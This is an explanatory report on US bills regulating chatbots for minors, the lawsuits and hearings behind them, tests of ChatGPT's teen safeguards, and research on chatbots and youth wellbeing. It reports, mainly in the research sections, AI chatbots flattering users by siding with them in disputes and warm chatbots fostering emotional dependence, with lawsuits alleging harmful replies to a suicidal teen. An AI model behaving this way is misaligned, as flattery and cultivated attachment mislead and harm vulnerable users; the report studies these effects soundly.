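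OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes protections that apply even if no parent has linked an account. Teens get break reminders and stricter limits on sensitive content. Under the accompanying rules, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teens' access to its AI characters, a few months after Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors. According to Peart and colleagues, Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

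### Do the new safeguards work?

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested several of OpenAI's safeguards, and its most serious criticism was of the alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teens who were suicidal, harming themselves or struggling with an eating disorder. They discussed these problems explicitly for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert within an hour, which is OpenAI's own target.

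OpenAI objected that alerts start working only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, a detail it added to a help page after the institute shared its findings. A spokesperson said that most of the testing may have ended before the alerts became active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that testers had linked several of the accounts for more than three hours and still received no alerts, NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported.

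The institute did receive four alerts during separate testing that lasted for weeks. Before the teen version launched, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. The institute suspects that ChatGPT sends alerts based on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than the seriousness of a particular message. But the accounts with a long history were also older, so OpenAI's explanation could account for some of the difference. The best evidence against the company comes from only a few accounts, which testers had linked for more than three hours.

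Age prediction also failed the institute's test. Testers registered accounts for 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version, even after a tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's system also draws on usage patterns, so it might do better with a child's account that is several months old. But a child could have many conversations without the teen protections before then.

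OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where ChatGPT showed a break reminder, the teen took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those teens would have stopped anyway, so it's hard to tell how much the reminders helped. The institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of each chat, not the total time a teen spends on ChatGPT.

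A parent's quiet hours did shut the app down as promised, but a teen could get around them by changing the device's time zone.

### How many users talk about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people may be in both groups.

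OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed definitions of worrying conversations, having outside clinicians review them, and using them to measure real traffic. The company warned that the figures could change materially as its methods improved. Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when something is this rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 discusses a suicide plan, and the detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. It would flag 0.15% of users, and a third of those would be false alarms. But the estimate covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who merely hint at their plans.

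OpenAI gave no separate figure for minors, so the estimate doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million are children. The company also didn't publish how often ChatGPT responds badly to these users, only that the rate of replies falling short of its standards had dropped by an estimated 65%. If 1% of the 1.2 million received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

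## Does chatbot use harm children's mental health or social development?

Researchers don't know yet. Most of the experiments on loneliness and dependence have used adults, and most studies of adolescents are one-off surveys, which can't show whether chatbots make teens unhappy or unhappy teens turn to chatbots. There is reasonable evidence that some adults grow attached to a chatbot without feeling better. The evidence for the sponsors' other claims, about lost friendships, memory and confusion between people and machines, is weaker or comes from studies of slightly different questions.

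### Emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults, whose average age was about 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial used GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first eight lawsuits against OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

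People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. This result is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned only the voice and the topic, and participants decided how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may have talked more as a result. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own subjects.

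Use was also light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, whereas Adam Raine allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. A related paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also examined more than three million real conversations. A subset of people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence, according to a summary in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*.

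A larger British trial varied the chatbot's behavior, which makes its results easier to interpret. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, altered the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned one to each person. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

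People who used a warm version of the chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended than people who used a cold one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that warmth produced one additional person with this pattern for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

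Sadness at the end of a chat is much milder than the dependence the families describe. Warmth also had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing over the month of the trial. People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics, but the difference was 0.06 standard deviations, too small to notice in any one person.

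The plaintiffs blame the chatbots' warmth, and moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, because very warm ones put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical 2025 models were not far below the level with the greatest effect. Access to a user's earlier conversations made little difference. This is some evidence against the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT's memory helped to create dependence, at least for adults who talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day.

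Evidence that adolescents become dependent on chatbots comes mainly from interviews, questionnaires and online posts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a research review, describes interview-based studies in which adolescents and young adults reported distress when they stopped using AI, lost sleep, social withdrawal and relapses after trying to cut down. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions relevant to teens and describes AI companions as an always-available first place to take a fear or secret. People who post about overreliance are likely to have had trouble with it, so posts like these can't show how common the problem is.

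### Do chatbots make teens lonely, or do lonely teens use chatbots?

A survey could find more loneliness among teens who use chatbots for company even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness, because lonely teens have more reason to want that company. For example, consider a group of 1,000 teens, of whom 200 are lonely. If 40% of the lonely teens and 10% of the others used chatbots for company, there would be 80 lonely users and 80 users who weren't lonely, so half of all users would be lonely. Among the 840 non-users, 120 would be lonely, or about 14%. Loneliness would be three and a half times as common among users.

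Now suppose chatbots do cause harm, and 8 of the 80 users who weren't lonely become lonely. The share of lonely users rises from 50% to 55%. A single survey could not distinguish this case from the first, because nobody would know that the share without harm was 50%. Researchers could do better by surveying the same teens twice and comparing how many of the users and non-users who weren't lonely at the start became lonely. Even then, a boy whose friendships were going wrong might have turned to a chatbot before he would have called himself lonely, and it would look as if the chatbot had caused his later loneliness.

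Few researchers have tracked adolescents' AI use and mental health over time. Nagata and colleagues describe one such study, of Chinese adolescents, in their review of mood and anxiety. Teens who were anxious or depressed at the start were more likely to become dependent on AI later, and this link was explained by their wish to escape their emotions and to find social connection. Teens who were dependent on AI at the start were not more likely to get worse. These results fit the idea that distress leads to dependence better than the idea that dependence leads to distress. But this is only one study, and its average results could hide a small group of teens who were badly affected.

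A year-long study of adults found some evidence that loneliness may lead to chatbot use and that chatbot use may lead to loneliness. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The case for harm therefore depends on the less stable measure, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said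 it was intuitive that lonely people would turn to AI, but more surprising that doing so could make them lonelier.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* found that, among 20,847 adults, those who used generative AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The difference was most apparent in younger users. Chance is an unlikely explanation in a sample this large, but a one-off survey of any size can't show whether AI use leads to depression or depression leads to AI use.

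Why people use chatbots may matter more than how often. In one study of young adults that Nagata and colleagues describe, people who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while people who used it for learning had less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Most teens use chatbots mainly for schoolwork and information, so a survey that counts only hours or days of use could mix a small group at risk with a much larger group that is doing fine. But the direction of cause is again unclear, because people who are already distressed are more likely to want emotional support.

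### Time with friends and family

Brian Schatz, one of the bill's sponsors, said chatbots are replacing some children's real relationships. A chatbot could do this by taking up time a child would have spent with other people, or by making other people seem like hard work. Children could feel lonelier even if they see other people just as often, so measures of loneliness are only indirect evidence for his claim.

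Chatting daily with a companion chatbot had no overall effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships in a 21-day trial, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In the trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat every day with the chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

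Guingrich and Graziano's comparison with word games is valuable because Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot. Fang's participants became slightly less sociable on average over the month, but the time of year could explain that. However, Guingrich and Graziano's trial lasted three weeks, a short time for a friendship to fade, and a trial of its size could miss a modest effect. The participants assigned to use Replika may also differ from people who would seek it out. Replika is meant for adults, so the result provides little evidence about a 13-year-old whose friendships are still forming.

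Studies of people who chose to use companions are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced human interaction. Stanford researchers found lower wellbeing among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People with few friends have less human contact to lose, but they also have fewer people who might notice a problem. Their wellbeing may also have been lower before they started using companions.

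The evidence on minors is mostly survey evidence from 2025, in which four in five teens who used AI companions said they spent more time with real friends than with the chatbots. Chatbot use could still be displacing time with friends, because a teen who went from ten hours a week with friends to six could still spend more time with them than with a chatbot.

### Flattery and quarrels

A sycophantic chatbot might damage friendships, even if it takes no time away from them, by convincing users that they were right in every quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models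 sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined themselves in it, then read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In another, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

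After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In both experiments, participants judged the sycophantic replies better and trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. That chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the result.

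This is some of the best causal evidence about chatbots and relationships, but it has limits. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised. The "dependence" in their title refers to participants' trust in the chatbot and willingness to use it again, which is very different from emotional dependence. The participants were adults discussing fairly low-stakes conflicts.

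A teenager with less practice at resolving quarrels could be more easily swayed by a chatbot, or could have friends who would quickly correct its version of events. An experiment described by Nagata and colleagues shows that machines can influence adolescents' choices. Those who saw an on-screen character encourage risk-taking took more risks, and those who saw one discourage it took fewer, so the influence can also benefit a child.

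### Memory

The Senate Commerce Committee claimed that chatbots may weaken "memory recall" but named no study. The claim resembles a finding from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They divided 54 people into three equal groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no help, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The participants were aged 18 to 39 and came from universities around Boston, according to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*.

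The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections between brain regions, by the researchers' measure, and were worse at quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without help and still showed weaker connections. Kosmyna and colleagues called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt", but described their findings as preliminary.

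Other scientists soon urged caution about the study, Scientific American reported in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed criticism in their comment on the MIT paper. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, nearly three times as many as the MIT study had. The MIT paper is also inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session, and it gives too little detail for other researchers to check the brain analysis.

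A simpler explanation for the quotation result than damage to memory is that people find it hard to quote sentences they did not write. Stanković and colleagues point out that the search-engine group quoted about as well as the people who had no help, so relying on a tool did not harm recall in general. A trial of 50 undergraduates, *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, looked for a longer-lasting effect. Two weeks after an essay task, students who had used a language model for it scored 6.50 on a new essay written without one, and the others scored 6.23. The margin of error was wide enough to hide a moderate effect in either direction.

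The most relevant experiment, reported in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, involved 405 students aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools. Each student studied two history passages, one with a chatbot alone and the other either with notes alone or with both notes and a chatbot. Three days later they took comprehension and retention tests, and the researchers analysed the results of 344 students.

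| Test (maximum score) | First group: chatbot only | First group: notes only | Second group: chatbot only | Second group: chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the text (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Students remembered and understood more after taking notes than after using the chatbot. Combining note-taking with the chatbot helped a little on the first two tests but not on free recall. Yet students thought the chatbot had helped them more than note-taking, which suggests that teens are poor judges of how much they are learning.

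Kreijkes and colleagues did not include a group that only read the passages, so their results can't show that using the chatbot made students remember less than reading alone. The chatbot may have helped less than notes did, or not at all. Remembering less of one passage is also not a loss of general memory ability. The experiment supports the claim that a chatbot can be a poor substitute for a study method that takes more effort, which is narrower than the sponsors' claim.

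There is some sign that chatbot use harms learning over longer periods. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of retention.

### Telling people from machines

By about age six, most children seem to understand that a machine is not alive. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) introduced 37 children aged 6 to 10 to a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures, and 95% said it was not alive. The children disagreed about whether it could think for itself or have feelings. Earlier research the paper cites found the same mix of beliefs about Amazon's Alexa and robots, with younger children more likely to overestimate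 how much a machine decides for itself.

The children correctly identified whether the SmartBot or a human teacher had made a text or picture 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while adults managed 59%. Children who used more technology at home did worse. But the sample was small and mostly from well-off white families, and recognising who made a picture is a different skill from understanding what kind of relationship one has with a chatbot.

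*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports experiments in which 287 children aged 6 to 9 saw identical-looking robots described as having different abilities. Between the ages of 7 and 8, children began to judge the robots by these descriptions of their minds. For factual questions, they trusted a robot described as able to think and perceive over one described as having feelings, but they showed no such preference for social questions.

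In an earlier study, *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), preschool and school-age children played with either a person or a robot, and there was no substantial overall difference in how much they trusted the two. Children can trust a machine and still know that it has less of a mind than a person. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, children attributed far more thoughts and feelings to a person than to a robot, with average scores of 4.6 and 2.7, and the score also depended on which robot they saw.

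None of these studies tested the sponsors' claim that using a chatbot weakens a child's ability to tell the two apart. The nearest evidence comes from the British trial with adults. After a month, people who had a warm version of the chatbot rated it about 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale from "tool" to "friend" than people who had a cold version did. They were also somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. Most still thought of the chatbot as a tool, but many were sad to lose it, so a reminder that a chatbot isn't a person may do little to prevent attachment.

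### Evidence that chatbots help

Some studies have found that AI companions relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. But researchers at Aalto University in Finland studied companion users' social media posts and concluded that initial comfort could give way to deeper distress, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026).

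A chatbot might also both help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by a chatbot at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. Students with good support from people in their lives got more of the benefit and less of the harm. If the same is true of younger teens, chatbots would be least helpful to those who lack support from other people and most need help.

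Purpose-built mental-health chatbots have better evidence of benefit than companion chatbots. They typically guide users through exercises from an established treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, rates the evidence for short-term symptom relief from structured programs as stronger, though a 2020 review of chatbots for depression found that many of the studies were small. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat mental illness and whose conversations they monitored. Among the 210 adults enrolled, those with access to Therabot had improved more after four weeks than those on a waiting list.

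Those results don't transfer easily to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Clinicians help design treatment chatbots and can watch for emergencies, while the makers of a companion chatbot may want it to keep people talking. It is also easy to do better than a waiting list, because the people on it get no treatment. Still, the trials make it hard to argue that talking to a machine about one's feelings is harmful in itself. Most young people who have asked a chatbot for mental-health advice say it was helpful, although, like the English students, they may not be the best judges of that.

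### What case reports and lawsuits add

Experiments can't easily detect rare disasters. If a chatbot contributed to the suicide of one user in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 people would almost certainly miss it, and researchers who foresaw the death would have stopped the trial. Case reports and lawsuits can reveal such events. They can also include months of messages, which show what happened in much more detail than a questionnaire does.

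Cases are most useful for suggesting how harm might occur, which researchers can then test. Nagata and colleagues discuss a review of documented cases that lists four roles AI might play in psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality. Intense use might set off symptoms for the first time, strengthen early ones, help a user build a false story message by message, or make the AI itself the subject of a delusion. In a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively, but this could again mean that vulnerable people seek out AI.

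Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from case reports, which don't show how many children used the chatbot in the same way or how many of those harmed would have come to harm anyway. Ten deaths among 10,000 users would be a rate 1,000 times higher than ten among 10 million. Lawsuits and case reports also tend to leave out cases where a chatbot helped, such as by persuading a teenager to call a friend, because families then have no reason to sue and doctors have little reason to write a report.

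Even the count of cases can be unreliable. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists numbered cases on chatbots and delusions, but "Case 8" is a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students and "Case 9" is a theoretical article about adolescents.

### What professional bodies advise

The American Psychological Association has issued guidance without waiting for firm evidence. In a June 2025 health advisory on adolescents, it called for healthy boundaries around simulated human relationships and noted that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy or intentions. In November 2025, it warned people not to rely on general chatbots or wellness apps instead of a qualified professional. Both recommendations make sense whether or not chatbots cause loneliness, because a teen in danger needs someone who can act.

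Paediatric advice focuses more on how a child uses technology than on a single limit for everyone. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that families make their own media plan and sets no universal time limit for teenagers. Nagata and colleagues, several of whom work in paediatrics, suggest that doctors ask why a teen uses AI and whether the teen relies on it emotionally, as well as how often. A teen who uses AI for an hour a day to study algebra would then cause less concern than one who talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes a day because nobody else will listen.

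### The study the bill would order

As introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, the bill would have the National Science Foundation study how chatbot companionship and sycophancy affect children and teens, and how chatbot design features contribute to both. The sponsors in effect acknowledge that they don't know whether chatbot companionship makes children more isolated, or which features would cause that.

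The list leaves out two of the sponsors' own claims, one about memory and the other that chatbots weaken a child's ability to tell human relationships from non-human ones. The foundation could perhaps study the second as part of its work on companionship, but the bill does not require it to.

The bill directs the foundation to draw on existing research and experts and, "where feasible", to collect new data through surveys, observation and experiments. Experiments will be the hardest to run, because an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers give a depressed 13-year-old a chatbot designed to create attachment. Researchers could more easily ask a randomly chosen group of families who already use chatbots to turn off notifications or memory for a few months, then compare their children's moods and friendships with those of children in the other families. This would test features the bill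 lets parents control.

The findings would be due one year after the bill became law, which is also when the family accounts would take effect. But the bill allows two years for the study, and if the foundation took that long, parents would have to choose their children's settings before the results came in.

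## How did the lawsuits influence Congress?

The lawsuits influenced Congress mainly through the parents who filed them. Three of them testified to senators in September 2025, seven months before Ted Cruz and his co-sponsors introduced the CHATBOT Act. Committee staff later said the bill drew on hearings, but the parents had mostly asked for something stronger than parental controls.

### What the parents asked for

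Josh Hawley's Judiciary subcommittee on crime held the hearing on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified, as did A.F., the Texas mother whose son survived. Hawley introduced her as Jane Doe. He had also invited Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and executives from other companies, but they declined, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

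Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked each witness to name one thing that companies or Congress could do. A.F. wanted companies to test chatbots and build in safeguards before releasing them. In her opening statement, she had also asked for outside certification and for families to keep the right to sue in open court. She said Character Technologies had forced her own case into private arbitration. Garcia wanted companies to verify ages and keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, which she considered unsafe for children in their current form. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave a similar answer but limited it to companion chatbots.

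Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum". He thought they would not fix the underlying problem, because he didn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to Adam either. Raine's only request in *Written Testimony* (2025) was that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT was safe or take GPT-4o off the market. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT five months later, without any order from Congress.

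None of the CHATBOT Act's four sponsors asked questions at the hearing, but one of them, Adam Schiff, later asked Raine in writing what parents and developers should look out for. Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied that shifting responsibility for a dangerous product to parents was "offensive, and it's ineffective". He wanted Congress to question Sam Altman, require safety testing and impose real penalties on companies that endanger children. He did not oppose parental controls, and he listed their complete absence as one of two failures in his son Adam's case. The other was that OpenAI had released a product that was not safe without a parent's supervision.

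Several senators thought the best remedy was more lawsuits. Hawley said Congress should start by letting victims and their parents sue, because he believed companies would not change until they faced juries. Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, promoted his AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The CHATBOT Act, by contrast, left families' rights to sue unchanged.

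### A cause of the bill, or only its setting?

The most direct evidence about the bill's origins is still committee staff's remark to Axios about recent hearings and parents' advocates, but Axios named no particular hearing, parent or lawsuit. Staff also said that AI companies had seen the bill and that they expected to make changes, so the companies also had a chance to shape it.

The courts also influenced the drafting. First Amendment challenges had defeated many state laws on children's online safety. The sponsors may have chosen parental controls over a ban partly because the staff wanted the bill to survive such challenges. A ban would cut minors off from lawful speech even if their parents approved. However, Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the bill still raises constitutional problems and would make companies collect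 more sensitive data about their users.

Congress was working on chatbots before the parents testified. Congress Docket's *CHAT Act* (2025) lists a Senate bill on age verification and protections for minors that was introduced 12 days before the hearing, so the testimony could not have prompted it. The lawsuits could still have influenced the bill, because Garcia had sued more than ten months before it was introduced and the Raines had sued nine days before.

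The hearing is more closely connected to Hawley's GUARD Act. Two days after the hearing, Hawley sent letters to five companies that cited the parents' testimony and demanded documents (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six weeks after chairing the hearing (U.S. Senate, *S. 3062*, 2026). Its ban on companion chatbots for minors matches Torney's request and part of Garcia's.

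The parents' requests fit the CHATBOT Act less well. As introduced, it included neither the outside certification A.F. requested nor the age limit Garcia requested, and it relied on the controls that Raine considered a bare minimum. The Senate Commerce Committee named 18 groups that supported the bill in August. The list did not include the Adam Raine Foundation, which Raine co-founded, or the two organisations that filed most of the early suits against OpenAI, though this doesn't mean that those three opposed the bill. One listed group, David's Legacy Foundation, works against cyberbullying, so the "parents' advocates" whom staff consulted may have included families with no connection to the chatbot cases.

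The bill's link to the lawsuits grew stronger after its introduction. Before the August vote, Cruz added several provisions from the SAFE KIDS Act, which Schiff and John Curtis had introduced in June, according to the Office of Senator John Curtis. One requires companies to alert a parent when a minor asks about suicide. Raine, a plaintiff, had told Schiff in writing that ChatGPT neither stopped such conversations with Adam nor alerted anyone. No public document shows that Schiff wrote the provision because of that answer, but he had read it, or at least requested it, eight months before he proposed the provision.

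The parents could have testified without suing, but the lawsuits had already made their stories public and organised the evidence. Raine's testimony repeated much of his complaint, including its count of how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide. It is therefore reasonable to call the lawsuits a contributing cause of Congress's interest in chatbots and, through Schiff, probably of some later provisions in the CHATBOT Act. The evidence is too limited to show that Cruz would not have introduced a bill without them.

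Other pressures pushed senators the same way. The Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026) cited an April 2026 Politico poll in which 43% of adults thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 33% thought the opposite. Andrew Zack of the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, told the paper that the incidents parents had described to Congress had combined in the public's mind with worries about data centres and the power grid. Maddie Daly of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thought the approaching midterm elections had increased interest in chatbot bills.

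### Four bills and their main ideas

Senators responded to the same kinds of harm with bills that assign responsibility differently.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main idea | Main requirements | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Ban | No companion chatbots for minors; age verification | Judiciary Committee approved it in April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz, Schatz | Parental control | Family accounts for children; parental consent for teens | Commerce Committee approved it in August 2026 |
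| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey | Limits on data and design | No advertising to minors in chatbots; limits on how long chatbots keep memories of minors' conversations | Commerce Committee approved it in August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Curtis, Schiff | Duties on companies to check their products | Risk assessments before children get access; yearly independent audits | Commerce Committee put parts of it into the CHATBOT and Youth AI Privacy Acts |

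A ban protects children whose parents have no time to supervise them, but the company has to know which users are children. Under Hawley's bill, that could mean checking government ID. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, worried about the privacy and security risks, though the Judiciary Committee's vote was unanimous. Daly feared that the definition of a companion would cover an airline's customer-service bot that expresses sympathy. Cruz voted for the bill but said it needed revisions, and described the ban as applying to all chatbots. If he is right, teenagers could lose ChatGPT even for homework, but on a narrower reading the ban might not have covered the product Adam Raine used.

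Cruz's own bill avoids that problem by treating all general chatbots alike and leaving the decision to parents, but it depends much more on parents paying attention. At the hearing, Hawley had pointed out that A.F. used screen-time limits and every parental control available to her, and that her son came to harm anyway.

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March 2026. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes it as a way to curb the business incentives behind harmful design. If a company can't advertise to a child through a chatbot, it has less reason to prolong the conversation, whether or not a parent is watching. Some incentive would remain, because companies also earn money from subscriptions, like the one Adam paid for.

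The SAFE KIDS Act comes closest to A.F.'s request for testing and outside certification. It would also stop chatbots from mimicking human emotions in ways that isolate children or foster unhealthy dependence, Ripon Advance reported. Curtis's office did not include its risk assessments, audits or limits on emotional mimicry when listing the provisions that had moved into the other two bills. The committee had taken up the more specific duties, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to AI. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association had asked for such reminders at the hearing.

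A single law could combine the parental controls, audits and limits on data in these bills. In late July, Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed another combination, parental safeguards with a ban on romantic interactions between chatbots and children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

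### The committee vote

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists the changes: a replacement text from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, and two amendments from Kim.

Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that bereaved parents were in the room, some holding pictures of their children. They included parents who blamed social media and parents who blamed chatbots. In his prepared remarks, Cruz thanked the parent advocates for their "tireless advocacy".

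The only reported disagreement over chatbots was about their memory, and it showed how parental control can conflict with limits on design. Cruz argued that parents should be able to let a chatbot keep a child's conversations for longer, because memory makes it more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory posed risks to children. Cantwell's position is closer to that of the Raines, who blame ChatGPT's memory for part of Adam's dependence on it. Under Cruz's proposal, parents could accept that risk for their child without knowing about it.

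### The dispute with the House

The House had already passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026). The package cleared that threshold by 11 votes. It includes safeguards for minors who use chatbots, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). But key senators gave it little chance in that form, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

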